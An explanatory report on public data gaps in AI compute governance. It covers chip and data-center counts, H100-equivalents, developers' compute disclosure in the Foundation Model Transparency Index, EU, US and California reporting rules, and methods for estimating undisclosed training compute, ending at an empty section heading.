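# Public data gaps in compute governance research

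## What compute governance research needs to know, and why it is rarely published

Compute governance is the attempt to steer artificial intelligence through the computing power it needs. This computing power, or "compute", includes the specialized chips, the data centers that house them, and the operations the chips carry out when a company trains a model or runs it for customers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for the idea. It argues that chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy once they are public. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Large installations are hard to hide because they draw tens of megawatts. Officials can count chips and look up their specifications, and one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all the advanced ones.

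Governments have four main tools for regulating compute. Export controls forbid the sale of advanced chips, or of the machines that make them, to certain countries. The United States has applied them broadly to AI chips bound for China since October 2022 and has changed the rules several times. Training-compute thresholds attach legal obligations to any model trained with more than a set number of operations. Reporting duties require developers or data center operators to tell a government about large training runs or large groups of chips. Checks on cloud customers require companies that rent out chips to find out who is renting them. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, combined the last three tools. It set a threshold of 10^26 operations, required notice of training runs above it and of very large groups of chips, and covered foreign customers who rented enough computing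 to reach it.

Judging whether such rules work requires data, and the field began with very little. In his 2021 survey of the field, *Transformative AI and Compute*, Lennart Heim wrote that researchers "first need to build the required dataset", and he shared two datasets with the survey. The main producer of open estimates today is Epoch AI, a research group that maintains public datasets on chip sales, chip ownership and use, data centers, and the training of individual models. It pieces them together from company accounts, customs records, satellite images, building permits and press reports.

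### Five quantities

The most basic number is how many AI chips the industry makes and sells. An AI chip is a processor built to do the massively parallel arithmetic needed to train and run models, such as Nvidia's data center GPUs or Google's TPUs. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million of them by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). This figure and its growth rate affect how long a compute threshold stays useful. A threshold that covers a handful of companies this year may cover dozens in three years if factories make enough chips.

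Researchers also need to know where the chips are and who owns them, especially to judge whether export controls keep advanced chips out of China. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of all the computing power in the country. A reader could conclude from the low figure that the controls work despite some smuggling, and from the high figure that they have largely failed.

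Chip owners often rent their chips to others, so researchers also need to know who runs work on them. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) describes arrangements in which one company supplies the building, power and cooling, a second owns the hardware, and a third rents it online, usually without knowing where the machines are. Export controls on hardware do not settle whether a company barred from buying a chip can rent the same chip abroad, which is why Sastry and colleagues describe customer checks as a patch for a loophole. Epoch AI estimates use separately from ownership in its *AI Chip Users* dataset.

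Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, determines which models fall under a compute threshold. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024, no publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations. By mid-2026, Epoch AI estimated the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. The ranking omits any developer that publishes nothing and leaves no trace from which others can work out a figure.

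The last quantity is inference compute, the compute used to run trained models for customers or inside the company. It helps determine how many copies of a capable model a company or a state could operate at once. Sastry and colleagues wrote that most AI compute already went to inference, but the evidence they could cite was thin and predated the release of ChatGPT. Google had reported that inference took 60% of the energy it spent on machine learning in 2019, 2020 and 2021. Nvidia had put the share of inference at 80% to 90%, and Amazon's cloud division had put it at 90%.

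### Units and a worked example

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or addition. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022 at about $34,000. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* lists its peak speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers. At that speed, one H100 would need about 1,600 years to perform 10^26 operations, and ten thousand would need 58 days.

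No real training run goes that fast, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilization is the share of the rated speed that a job achieves. At 40% utilization, the 58 days become 146. A run that uses 16-bit numbers, on which the chip works about half as fast, takes roughly twice as long as that. If outsiders know that a company ran 10,000 H100s for 150 days with 8-bit numbers, they still need the utilization figure to tell whether the run crossed the threshold in the 2023 order. The total is 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% utilization, which is below the threshold, and 1.3 × 10^26 at 50%, which is above it.

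A cluster is a set of chips on one site with network links fast enough for them to work on one job. The 2023 order required companies to report clusters in a single data center with more than 10^20 operations per second and links above 100 gigabits per second. At the H100's 8-bit rating, the computing threshold equals about 50,000 chips. Sastry and colleagues give a 20,000-chip cluster announced by Amazon as an example of a large system, and it would reach about two fifths of that threshold.

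Operators rarely publish the FLOP/s of their sites, so researchers often start from electricity. IT power is the peak draw of the computing equipment, excluding cooling and losses. Pilz and Heim estimate that 20 megawatts of IT power can run about 16,000 H100 chips. They divide 20 megawatts by 10.2 kilowatts, the capacity of a server with eight H100s, and multiply by eight.

That calculation assumes that all 20 megawatts reach the servers. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power, so a site that draws 25 megawatts to feed 20 megawatts of equipment has a PUE of 1.25. Pilz and Heim report that supporting infrastructure usually takes 10% to 40% of the total, and as little as 5% in the best facilities, giving PUEs of about 1.05 to 1.67. A building with 20 megawatts in total could then hold 14,900 H100s at the lowest PUE and 9,400 at the highest.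 The power figure for an H100 also depends on what is included. The chip alone is rated at 700 watts, the chip and its share of the server come to about 1,275, and SemiAnalysis counts 1,370 with cooling. Dividing a site's total power by 700 watts therefore gives nearly twice the actual number of chips.

### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

Chips differ in speed, so a count of 20 million chips is a poor measure of computing capacity. The common solution is to convert the count to H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated the world total at more than 15 million H100e.

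The H100e is based on rated arithmetic speed, and Epoch AI calls it "an imperfect proxy". It also counts chips that buyers have received but not yet switched on. More importantly, arithmetic speed is often not what limits a chip's performance. For example, a language model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up 70 gigabytes when each parameter is stored at 8 bits. To produce one token, which is a word or part of one, the chip must read every parameter from memory and perform about two operations with each. An H100 can read 3.35 terabytes a second, enough to go through the model 48 times, while its arithmetic units could handle about 14,000 passes. A single user therefore gets at most 48 tokens a second, which leaves well over 99% of the chip's rated speed unused.

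Operators recover much of the loss by serving many users from each read. But each user's conversation also takes up memory, so a chip with more memory, faster memory or better links to other chips can serve far more users than another chip with the same rated speed. AMD's MI300X counts as 1.32 H100e, but it has 2.4 times the H100's memory and 1.58 times its memory bandwidth, according to the specifications in SemiAnalysis' *MI300X vs H100*.

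The gap is very wide for newer hardware. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposed an index for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that the index puts Nvidia's GB300 at about 25 times the H100's capacity for running AI agents, though its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. Part of the difference comes from wiring, since chips of the same generation each serve about 1.9 times as much when linked in groups of 72 as in groups of eight. These figures are modeled for one kind of workload, and the ratios would differ for others. The choice of measure also changes estimates of growth across the industry. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that growth with a 2.6-fold rise in 8-bit compute over the same period.

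Laws still tend to use rated speed, since anyone can read it off a specification sheet. US export controls rely on "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit width of the numbers. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, calculates that Nvidia's H100 exceeds the limits almost tenfold. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay under them. Such limits restrict training more reliably than inference, because a slower chip with good memory can still perform well at inference.

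### Why companies do not publish

Companies withhold much of this data for ordinary commercial reasons. If a chip designer published its sales by model, customers and rivals could work out its prices. If a developer published its training compute, competitors could see what it had spent and, judging by the quality of the resulting model, how efficient its methods were. Epoch AI notes that companies do not disclose exact sales for most chips and most periods. Nvidia has given the most informative figures. Firms that rent out data center space are fairly well documented, but those that build data centers for themselves seldom report, and the biggest technology companies mostly build for themselves. Pilz and Heim could only estimate, with 70% confidence, that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts.

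Information about the leading machines was easier to find when public laboratories owned more of them. Anyone can look up Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy with around 13,000 Nvidia A100 chips and a capacity of about 10 megawatts. In the clusters that Epoch AI tracks, companies' share of computing power rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, and companies have no funding agency or academic users to whom they must describe their equipment. Sastry and colleagues also contrast how much OpenAI disclosed about GPT-2 in 2019 with how little it disclosed about GPT-4 in 2023, and they expect leading developers to disclose even less in future. Even developers who release a model openly may not disclose how they made it. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform in May 2026 and found information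 on training hardware for few of them.

Sanctions give some companies a stronger motive to withhold information. A Chinese firm that holds smuggled chips can hardly list them, and one that trains on domestic hardware may not want to draw Washington's attention to its supplier. Hugging Face notes wide press reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, trains on Huawei's Ascend chips, though DeepSeek's own model documentation does not mention this. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the omission reflects fear of sanctions or ordinary commercial caution.

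Companies have no general duty to publish data on compute. Their accounts must state revenue in dollars, but not chip sales by type and destination, and when the law requires them to report on AI models, they report mostly to regulators. Governments also have a reason to keep what they receive confidential. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator's records of who has how much compute could become a prime target for espionage.

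Some of the missing numbers may not exist anywhere in usable form. One data center can run bank websites, video streaming and AI training, and Pilz and Heim judged it infeasible to separate the AI part of the industry from the rest. They also found the industry's terms imprecise. For example, an operator's figure for the size of a site in square meters may cover the whole campus, the building, or only the floor space available for servers.

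## What AI developers disclose to the public and to regulators

A few developers publish their training compute, and a group led from Stanford University has tracked which ones do since 2023. Its Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about how they build, test and distribute their flagship models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) is the third edition and covers 13 companies. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. On the nine questions about compute, the companies averaged 26%.

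The team contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, and the team compiled reports for six more from public documents. Microsoft, Nvidia, Apple and seven others did not take part, and one of these ten replied that it did not see itself as an AI developer. Two team members scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then object or supply more information, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

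Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report* includes the Foundation Model Transparency Index's scoring rules for compute. The report covers Writer, a US company that sells AI to businesses.

| Indicator | What earns the point |
|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | Total operations to one significant figure, with the method |
| Compute including research | The same, with experiments added |
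| Duration | Calendar time and chip-hours, with the type of chip |
| Hardware | Type and number of chips |
| Compute provider | The cloud company, or a statement that the developer owns the cluster |
| Energy | Megawatt-hours, with the method |
| Carbon emissions | Tons of CO2, with the method |
| Water | Volume of clean water, with the method |
| Internal allocation | Each team's share of compute |

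A developer can also earn the energy, carbon and water points without giving a number, if it explains which information it lacks and why. This rule exists because developers that rent their chips may depend on a cloud company for this data.

IBM and Writer met all nine indicators. DeepSeek met the four on duration, hardware, provider and internal allocation. AI21 Labs and Meta met two each. Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI met only the provider indicator, which was easy for them because they own their machines. Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and OpenAI met none.

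Only two of 13 companies published their training compute, the figure on which compute thresholds depend, and neither had a model near the thresholds. Writer reported 1.2 × 10^24 operations, about an eightieth of 10^26. IBM put the cost of its final pretraining run at $2 million. Wan and colleagues observe that the models that used the most compute, by Epoch AI's estimates, come from the developers that disclose the least.

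### How to read the scores

Companies changed their behavior less than the fall in the average score from 58 to 40 suggests. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made several of the others stricter. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI also joined the list of companies, and their scores of between 14 and 32 pulled the average down. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell by only five or six points, because large gains at IBM and Writer offset part of the losses elsewhere.

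Some companies, however, withdrew information about compute. AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10^23 operations for its flagship model in 2024 but gave no figure for the next one. OpenAI named Microsoft's Azure as its provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta had disclosed that it used 16,000 A100 chips, but for Llama 4 it gave only chip-hours, 7.38 million on H100s. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74% a year earlier. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and that British lawmakers complained about how late Google released its documents for Gemini 2.5.

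A zero on the index can mean that the scorers missed a document. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, found many such errors in the first edition. For example, the scorers had recorded no details of the data for a model called BLOOM-Z, although its model card linked to extensive documentation. In 2025 the scorers checked for this problem by running an AI agent alongside their own search on the six companies that had not written reports. The agent found extra material on an average of 13 indicators per company, but almost none of it concerned data, compute or the other inputs to training, so the zeros for compute are probably accurate.

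Transparency scores can hide useful partial information. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gives Google no point for hardware because it did not state how many chips it used to train Gemini 2.5. But Google disclosed the type of chip, TPUv5p, and that it had used several groups of 8,960 chips in more than one data center. A researcher can infer that the run had at least 17,920 chips available.

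Conversely, a full score doesn't guarantee reliable numbers. Writer calculated its 1.2 × 10^24 operations with a standard rule of thumb, multiplying six by the number of parameters active for each token (50 billion) and the number of training tokens (4 trillion). It also reported 340,000 chip-hours on a mix of A100s and H100s. Together, these figures imply about 980 trillion operations per second for each chip, which is 99% of an H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers and about three times an A100's. The figures are consistent only if Writer used 8-bit numbers on H100s alone. Another of its answers lists 512 H100s and no A100s, contradicting the reported mix. The energy figure also looks too low, since it is based on 0.4 kilowatts per chip including overhead, while an H100 alone is rated at 0.7.

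Writer's costs are also hard to reconcile. The launch announcement, Amazon's *Writer releases new adaptive reasoning LLM Palmyra X5 with 1M context window* (2025), put the cost of training at $1 million in GPUs, while the index report gives $6 million for compute. Perhaps the smaller sum covers only the final run. But Writer also reported that all the experiments and the final run together took 3 × 10^25 operations, so the total would be 25 times the compute of the final run at only six times the cost. Nobody audits the answers companies give to the index, which rewards them for answering.

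The gap between 1.2 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 also shows how much depends on what a developer counts. The larger number is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and the smaller one is far below it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a set of counting rules from an industry body whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, leaves out versions of a model that the developer discarded and operations that a chip repeats only to save memory. These rules suit measuring what went into the finished model, but a researcher estimating how much compute a company needs to produce such a model would want the discarded work included.

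A similar problem arises with distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that policies typically count only the student's training run. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train. A developer could therefore report the student's training compute truthfully without showing how much compute was needed to create the model.

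### Searching for traces of the chips

The index covers 13 companies in depth. In a June 2026 study, Hugging Face instead looked for one fact, the type of training chip, across the 4,000 most downloaded models on its platform. Its software searched each model's card (the page that describes the model) and any linked research paper or code repository for terms that point to a chip manufacturer. Strong signals included "CUDA", Nvidia's programming platform, and "Trainium", Amazon's training chip. Weaker ones included the names of individual chips, such as A100. Where the evidence was weak, a language model read it and made the decision.

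The software found signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 of the 3,876 models in the results, or 41%. It found no sign of any chip manufacturer for more than 40% of the models.

The true share of models without disclosure is probably higher, because "CUDA" often appears in instructions for running a model, which reveal little about the hardware used to train it. The search could also miss real disclosures. It did not cover some chipmakers, such as Cerebras and SambaNova, and Hugging Face acknowledges that some Chinese developers name their hardware only in Chinese-language announcements. EleutherAI's warning against relying on limited keyword searches, made in its critique of the index, applies here too. Hugging Face has published its code and data, so others can check how much these errors matter.

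The choice of models limits the study more than the search method does. Ranking models by downloads excludes the main models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which people cannot download. Downloads also measure popularity rather than size, so a small, old model that thousands of programs fetch automatically may rank far above a very large one that few people have the hardware to run. The study therefore shows what open developers in general tend to document, but provides little evidence about the training runs that compute thresholds target. For closed models, Hugging Face cites Epoch AI's database of notable models, which lists training hardware for 38% of them. Some of those entries rely on outside reports, so developers themselves must have disclosed the hardware for less than 38%. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, but neither has disclosed which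 chips it used to train which models.

Even a clear answer would cover only the type of chip, which is not enough to calculate a model's training compute.

### What the law requires, and who sees it

The European Union's AI Act has the most extensive rules. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The developer must also keep technical documentation that covers the computing resources used for training, including the number of operations, the training time and the energy consumption. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

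The EU AI Act gives regulators access to a model's training compute figure but does not require developers to publish it. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request the documentation that contains the figure, and they must protect any trade secrets in it. The public summary of training data need not mention compute. Companies that build products on the model receive separate documents, and the Act does not list training compute among the required contents. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list need not give their compute.

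A voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign as a way to comply, encourages them to consider publishing what they document. The code has had no visible effect on compute disclosure so far. Of the seven companies in the index that signed the code in full, Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI scored zero on compute. But the code came out during scoring, and Wan and colleagues doubt that it influenced the results.

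In the United States, the October 2023 executive order would have required companies to report more than the EU does, because it covered planned training runs and the location and total computing power of large clusters as well as models. It also set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry and keep it confidential. The figures would have gone to the government and not to the public. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to collect the reports every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. No federal law has replaced the order, so developers now have no general duty to report training compute to the federal government.

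California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a report when they release such a model, and those with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. But the law doesn't require developers to state the training compute in any of these documents or to report it routinely to the state. If a company publishes a report because the law requires it, readers can infer that the model's training exceeded 10^26 operations, but not by how much. A company may also publish the same kind of report voluntarily for a smaller model.

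| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Who receives the training compute figure |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The Commission, and national authorities on request |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | The federal government until January 2025, now nobody |
| California's frontier AI law | 10^26 | Nobody |

Securities law has made some figures public that AI law has not. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Epoch AI took their spending on research and development compute from their filings. Z.ai had not replied when the index team contacted it. The filings measure compute in money rather than operations, and they do not cover all of 2025. They are probably still more reliable than voluntary answers to a questionnaire, because investors depend on them and false statements in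 a prospectus carry legal penalties.

### The dispute over confidentiality

Google has made the most detailed public case for withholding compute figures. In its answers to the index, it argued that competitors could work out its approach from the number of operations, combined with parameter counts and facts about architecture and data. It added that "bad actors" could use the same facts to reverse-engineer its models and find security weaknesses. It also questioned whether total compute is still a good guide to a model's capabilities or risks, because methods keep getting more efficient. Anthropic was briefer, stating in its file that the information for 27 of the 100 indicators is proprietary.

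Google is right that the numbers can be combined to reveal how much data a model was trained on. Writer used 1.2 × 10^24 operations to train a model with 50 billion active parameters. Dividing the number of operations by six times the number of active parameters gives 4 trillion tokens of training data. For a frontier developer, the ratio of data to parameters is a valuable result of expensive experiments.

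Total training compute alone reveals much less. A run of 10^26 operations is consistent with 500 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, or a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, among many other combinations. A developer that keeps its parameter count secret could therefore publish its compute to one significant figure without revealing how it divided that compute between model size and training data. Competitors would still get a rough idea of its spending and efficiency, which is a real disadvantage, though a smaller one than Google describes.

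The security argument is weaker, because it is hard to see how an attacker could use a rounded total of operations to break into a system or copy a model. Google and Anthropic both publish enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn the index's point for it, and Wan and colleagues argue that disclosure at this level does little or no harm to security. Developers also cannot object that there is no agreed method for counting training compute, an objection Google makes about energy. Google endorses the Frontier Model Forum's method for counting training compute but declines to publish the result.

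Wan and colleagues see the wide spread of scores as evidence that secrecy is a choice, since IBM operates in the same market as everyone else and answered every question about compute. This only partly answers Google. IBM and Writer sell mainly to businesses, which want assurances about the models they buy, and they do not compete to build the largest ones. They may simply have less to lose. (The Stanford center that houses the index has partnerships with both IBM and Google, which the paper discloses and says did not affect the scores.)

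Publishing compute figures would be useful even if Google is right to doubt that compute is a good measure of risk. Lawmakers already use compute to decide which models to regulate, and outsiders need the figures to judge whether the laws cover the right ones. The figures would also help show whether compute is becoming a worse guide to capability.

One option between full publication and secrecy is for developers to publish their figures a year or two after a model's release, when the figures would reveal less about current plans. Researchers could still use them to measure growth and check their own estimates, but the figures would come too late for anyone deciding how to treat a new model.

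Regulators could also publish totals, such as the number of models above each threshold and their combined compute. Starting in 2027, California's emergency services office must publish anonymized, aggregated reports on safety incidents. But totals conceal individual companies' figures poorly when they cover only a few companies. If only three developers have trained models above 10^26 operations, each can subtract its own compute from the total to learn how much the other two used combined.

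Another option is a model registry, an official list on which developers must enter their models. China's internet regulator already publishes a simple version, which names the generative AI services that have completed its filing process and the companies behind them. The EU's list of models with systemic risk would be another. Neither has to include compute. A registry could give compute as a range, such as 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, and keep the exact value confidential. Ranges would be enough to count how many models a threshold covers and track how quickly that number grows, but not to compare two developers' efficiency, which is the information developers most want to protect.

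A confidential registry would also be a target for spies, a risk that Sastry and colleagues warn applies to any government record of who holds compute. Publishing ranges does not remove this risk, because the regulator still holds the exact values. A regulator could reduce it by collecting only ranges, but it would then have little information for checking whether a developer had reported its compute correctly.

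## Estimating the training compute of undisclosed models

Few developers publish their training compute, so most figures that researchers and officials quote are outsiders' estimates. Epoch AI keeps its own estimates in a public database of AI models that goes back to 1950. The database holds 3,731 models, and 1,429 of them (38%) have a figure for training compute, according to *Records*, Epoch AI's guide to the database's fields. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* dates the latest update to November 24, 2026.

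Staff copy the training compute figure from the developer's paper if it gives one, and otherwise estimate it from whatever other information they can find. They have parameter counts for 64% of the models, the type of training chip for 32%, the number of chips for 23% and the training time for 15%. They have utilization for only 63 models, or 2%, so nearly every hardware-based estimate has to assume a value for it.

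The database marks 1,128 models as notable. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model qualifies if it has over 5,000 citations (1,000 in the database's FAQ), has over a million monthly users, was the best of its time at some task of real interest, or has similar historical importance. It also qualifies if it cost more than $1 million to train, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model if that is higher. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 operations, but only 156 of these were notable. The gap should be much smaller for the largest training runs, because a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million on H100s at $2 an hour and 40% utilization.

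Each entry also has a confidence label, which stands for a 90% interval. "Confident" means that the true value is probably within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. A "Confident" estimate of 2 × 10^25 operations therefore covers a range from 6.7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25, which does not settle whether the model is above a threshold of 10^25. A "Speculative" estimate of the same size covers 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26. The label describes the least certain of the values on file for a model, and those values may not include compute. For example, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has the label "Confident" but no compute figure.

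### Counting operations

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to the database's methods, prefers counting operations when the developer has disclosed enough about the model and its data. The count uses the same rule of thumb that Writer applied to its own model, six operations per parameter per token. Two of the six come from processing the token, when the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum. During training, the computer also works backward through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations.

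Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and published both of the numbers that the rule needs. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This estimate is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25, and the rule of thumb's error is much smaller than that. Epoch AI tests a more exact method on the model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design behind today's language models. Adding up the operations layer by layer gives 7.0 × 10^18, while the rule of thumb gives 9.6 × 10^18, or 38% more. Most of the difference comes from tables that store a list of numbers for each word, which add parameters but almost no arithmetic. These tables make up a tiny share of the parameters in a model of Llama's size. The rule also leaves out some arithmetic that grows with the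 length of the text, so it can underestimate compute for models trained on very long documents.

Misreading the inputs causes larger errors. Some developers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single operation, which halves the total. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only part of the network. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token. Putting the larger number into the formula would overstate its training compute more than tenfold.

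### Working from chips and time

Developers sometimes reveal their hardware but not their data, and sometimes the hardware details leak. Researchers can then estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chip's peak speed and the utilization. Epoch AI puts typical utilization in large training runs at 30% to 50%.

Meta disclosed enough about its earlier Llama 2-70B to check the two methods against each other. Training took 1.72 million hours on A100 chips, which have a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilization, this comes to 7.7 × 10^23 operations. Counting operations from the model's 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens gives 8.4 × 10^23, only 9% more. The results are this close partly because 40% was a good guess. Utilization of 30% would have given 5.8 × 10^23 and 50% would have given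 9.7 × 10^23, though both are still within a third of the count based on parameters and tokens.

OpenAI has never published the equivalent numbers for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in an online publication about AI, cites leaked data analyzed by SemiAnalysis, which suggest about 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days. With 95 days, the calculation is:

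25,000 chips × 95 days × 86,400 seconds × 312 trillion FLOP/s ≈ 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP at full speed

At one third utilization, the estimate of GPT-4's training compute is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure as in Epoch AI's list of large models. Across the usual range of utilization and the full range of training days, the estimate varies from 1.8 × 10^25 to 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. It would fall below 10^25 FLOP only if GPT-4's chips had run at less than about 16% of their peak speed.

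All of this depends on the leak being accurate. If OpenAI had used half as many chips as reported, the range would be 0.9 × 10^25 to 1.7 × 10^25, and GPT-4 could be on either side of the threshold. Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a "Speculative" estimate because the reporting is secondhand. A factor of 31 seems too cautious for a model whose chips and training time have both been reported, but there is no rigorous way to decide how much to trust a leak.

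The number format used in training can affect a compute estimate as much as the number of chips. The paper on MedBERT, a small medical model, reports one week of training on one Nvidia V100 but not the number format, which alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

When a model's chip-hours are unknown, researchers can estimate its training compute from its training cost. Comments from Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. At $2 an hour, $30 million buys 15 million hours on an H100, or about 2.1 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilization. Epoch AI used the comments to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 operations. It estimated Mistral Large's compute similarly, from the training cost and a French cloud company's price list.

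Estimates can conflict even when a company talks openly about its hardware. xAI and its founder, Elon Musk, have said a good deal about the company's training clusters, and Epoch AI rates its own estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok-3 as high-precision. Yet Transformer reports that some people put xAI's largest run at 10^27 FLOP, a figure it calls dubious, while others put it nearer 10^26.

### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

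Some developers disclose neither their data nor their hardware, but almost all publish benchmark scores. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, so a score gives some indication of training compute. For each benchmark, Epoch AI takes models whose compute is known and fits a curve relating their scores to the logarithm of their training compute. The curve is S-shaped because scores start low, rise steeply and then level off near the maximum. The point on the curve that matches an undisclosed model's score gives an estimate of its compute. The final estimate is the median across all available benchmarks.

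In its simplest form, with the score s as a fraction of the maximum and x as the logarithm of compute, the curve and its inverse are:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

x = m + (1/k) × ln(s / (1 − s))

Here m is the point at which models get half the questions right, and k is the steepness of the curve. In the inverse, a difference of one percentage point changes x about five times as much near a score of 95% as it does near 50%. Easy tests are therefore of little use, because a few badly worded questions could shift the compute estimate a long way.

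The main difficulty is that developers keep finding ways to get better scores from the same compute. Epoch AI tries to allow for this by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. To test the method, it left out a model with known compute, refitted the curves and compared the model's estimated compute with the true value. It also ran the test with the whole Llama 3 family left out.

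| Model left out | True compute (10^24 FLOP) | Estimate (10^24 FLOP) | Estimate divided by true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 | 15 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38 | 26 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (family left out) | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (family left out) | 6.3 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (family left out) | 38 | 46 | 1.2 |

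On average the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The test was small, with only seven estimates for six models. Five of the seven were too high, as one would expect if developers were becoming more efficient. The method overestimated the compute for DeepSeek-V2 more than fourfold, and that model came from a company known for using its chips efficiently. Five of the estimates were for models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, and the method put two of those, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B, above that level.

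The closed models for which researchers most need this method may be more efficient than the open models Epoch AI used to fit the curves. If so, the real errors are probably larger than the test suggests, and more of them are overestimates.

Estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, differ widely by method. Epoch AI's list of large models gives 6.4 × 10^25 operations, a figure imputed from benchmarks. In separate work on OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, that the model was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Assuming 16-bit numbers and 40% utilization, that amounts to 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.6 × 10^26 operations, which is two to nine times the benchmark figure and above the 10^26 threshold in California's law. The hardware evidence deserves more weight here because GPT-4.5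 may have scored worse than its compute would predict, and many people did find it disappointing.

Researchers also need to exclude imputed figures from some studies, such as tests of whether compute predicts benchmark scores, because the results would partly reflect the curve used to impute the figures. Epoch AI warns against this use and labels each estimate with its method so that users can filter out the imputed ones.

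Video models have no standard benchmarks, so the evidence for them is weaker still. Meta reported training Movie Gen with slightly less than 10^25 operations. Epoch AI reasoned that OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 probably exceeded 10^25, since people preferred their output and both companies had more chips than Meta's run would have needed.

### How many models exceed the thresholds

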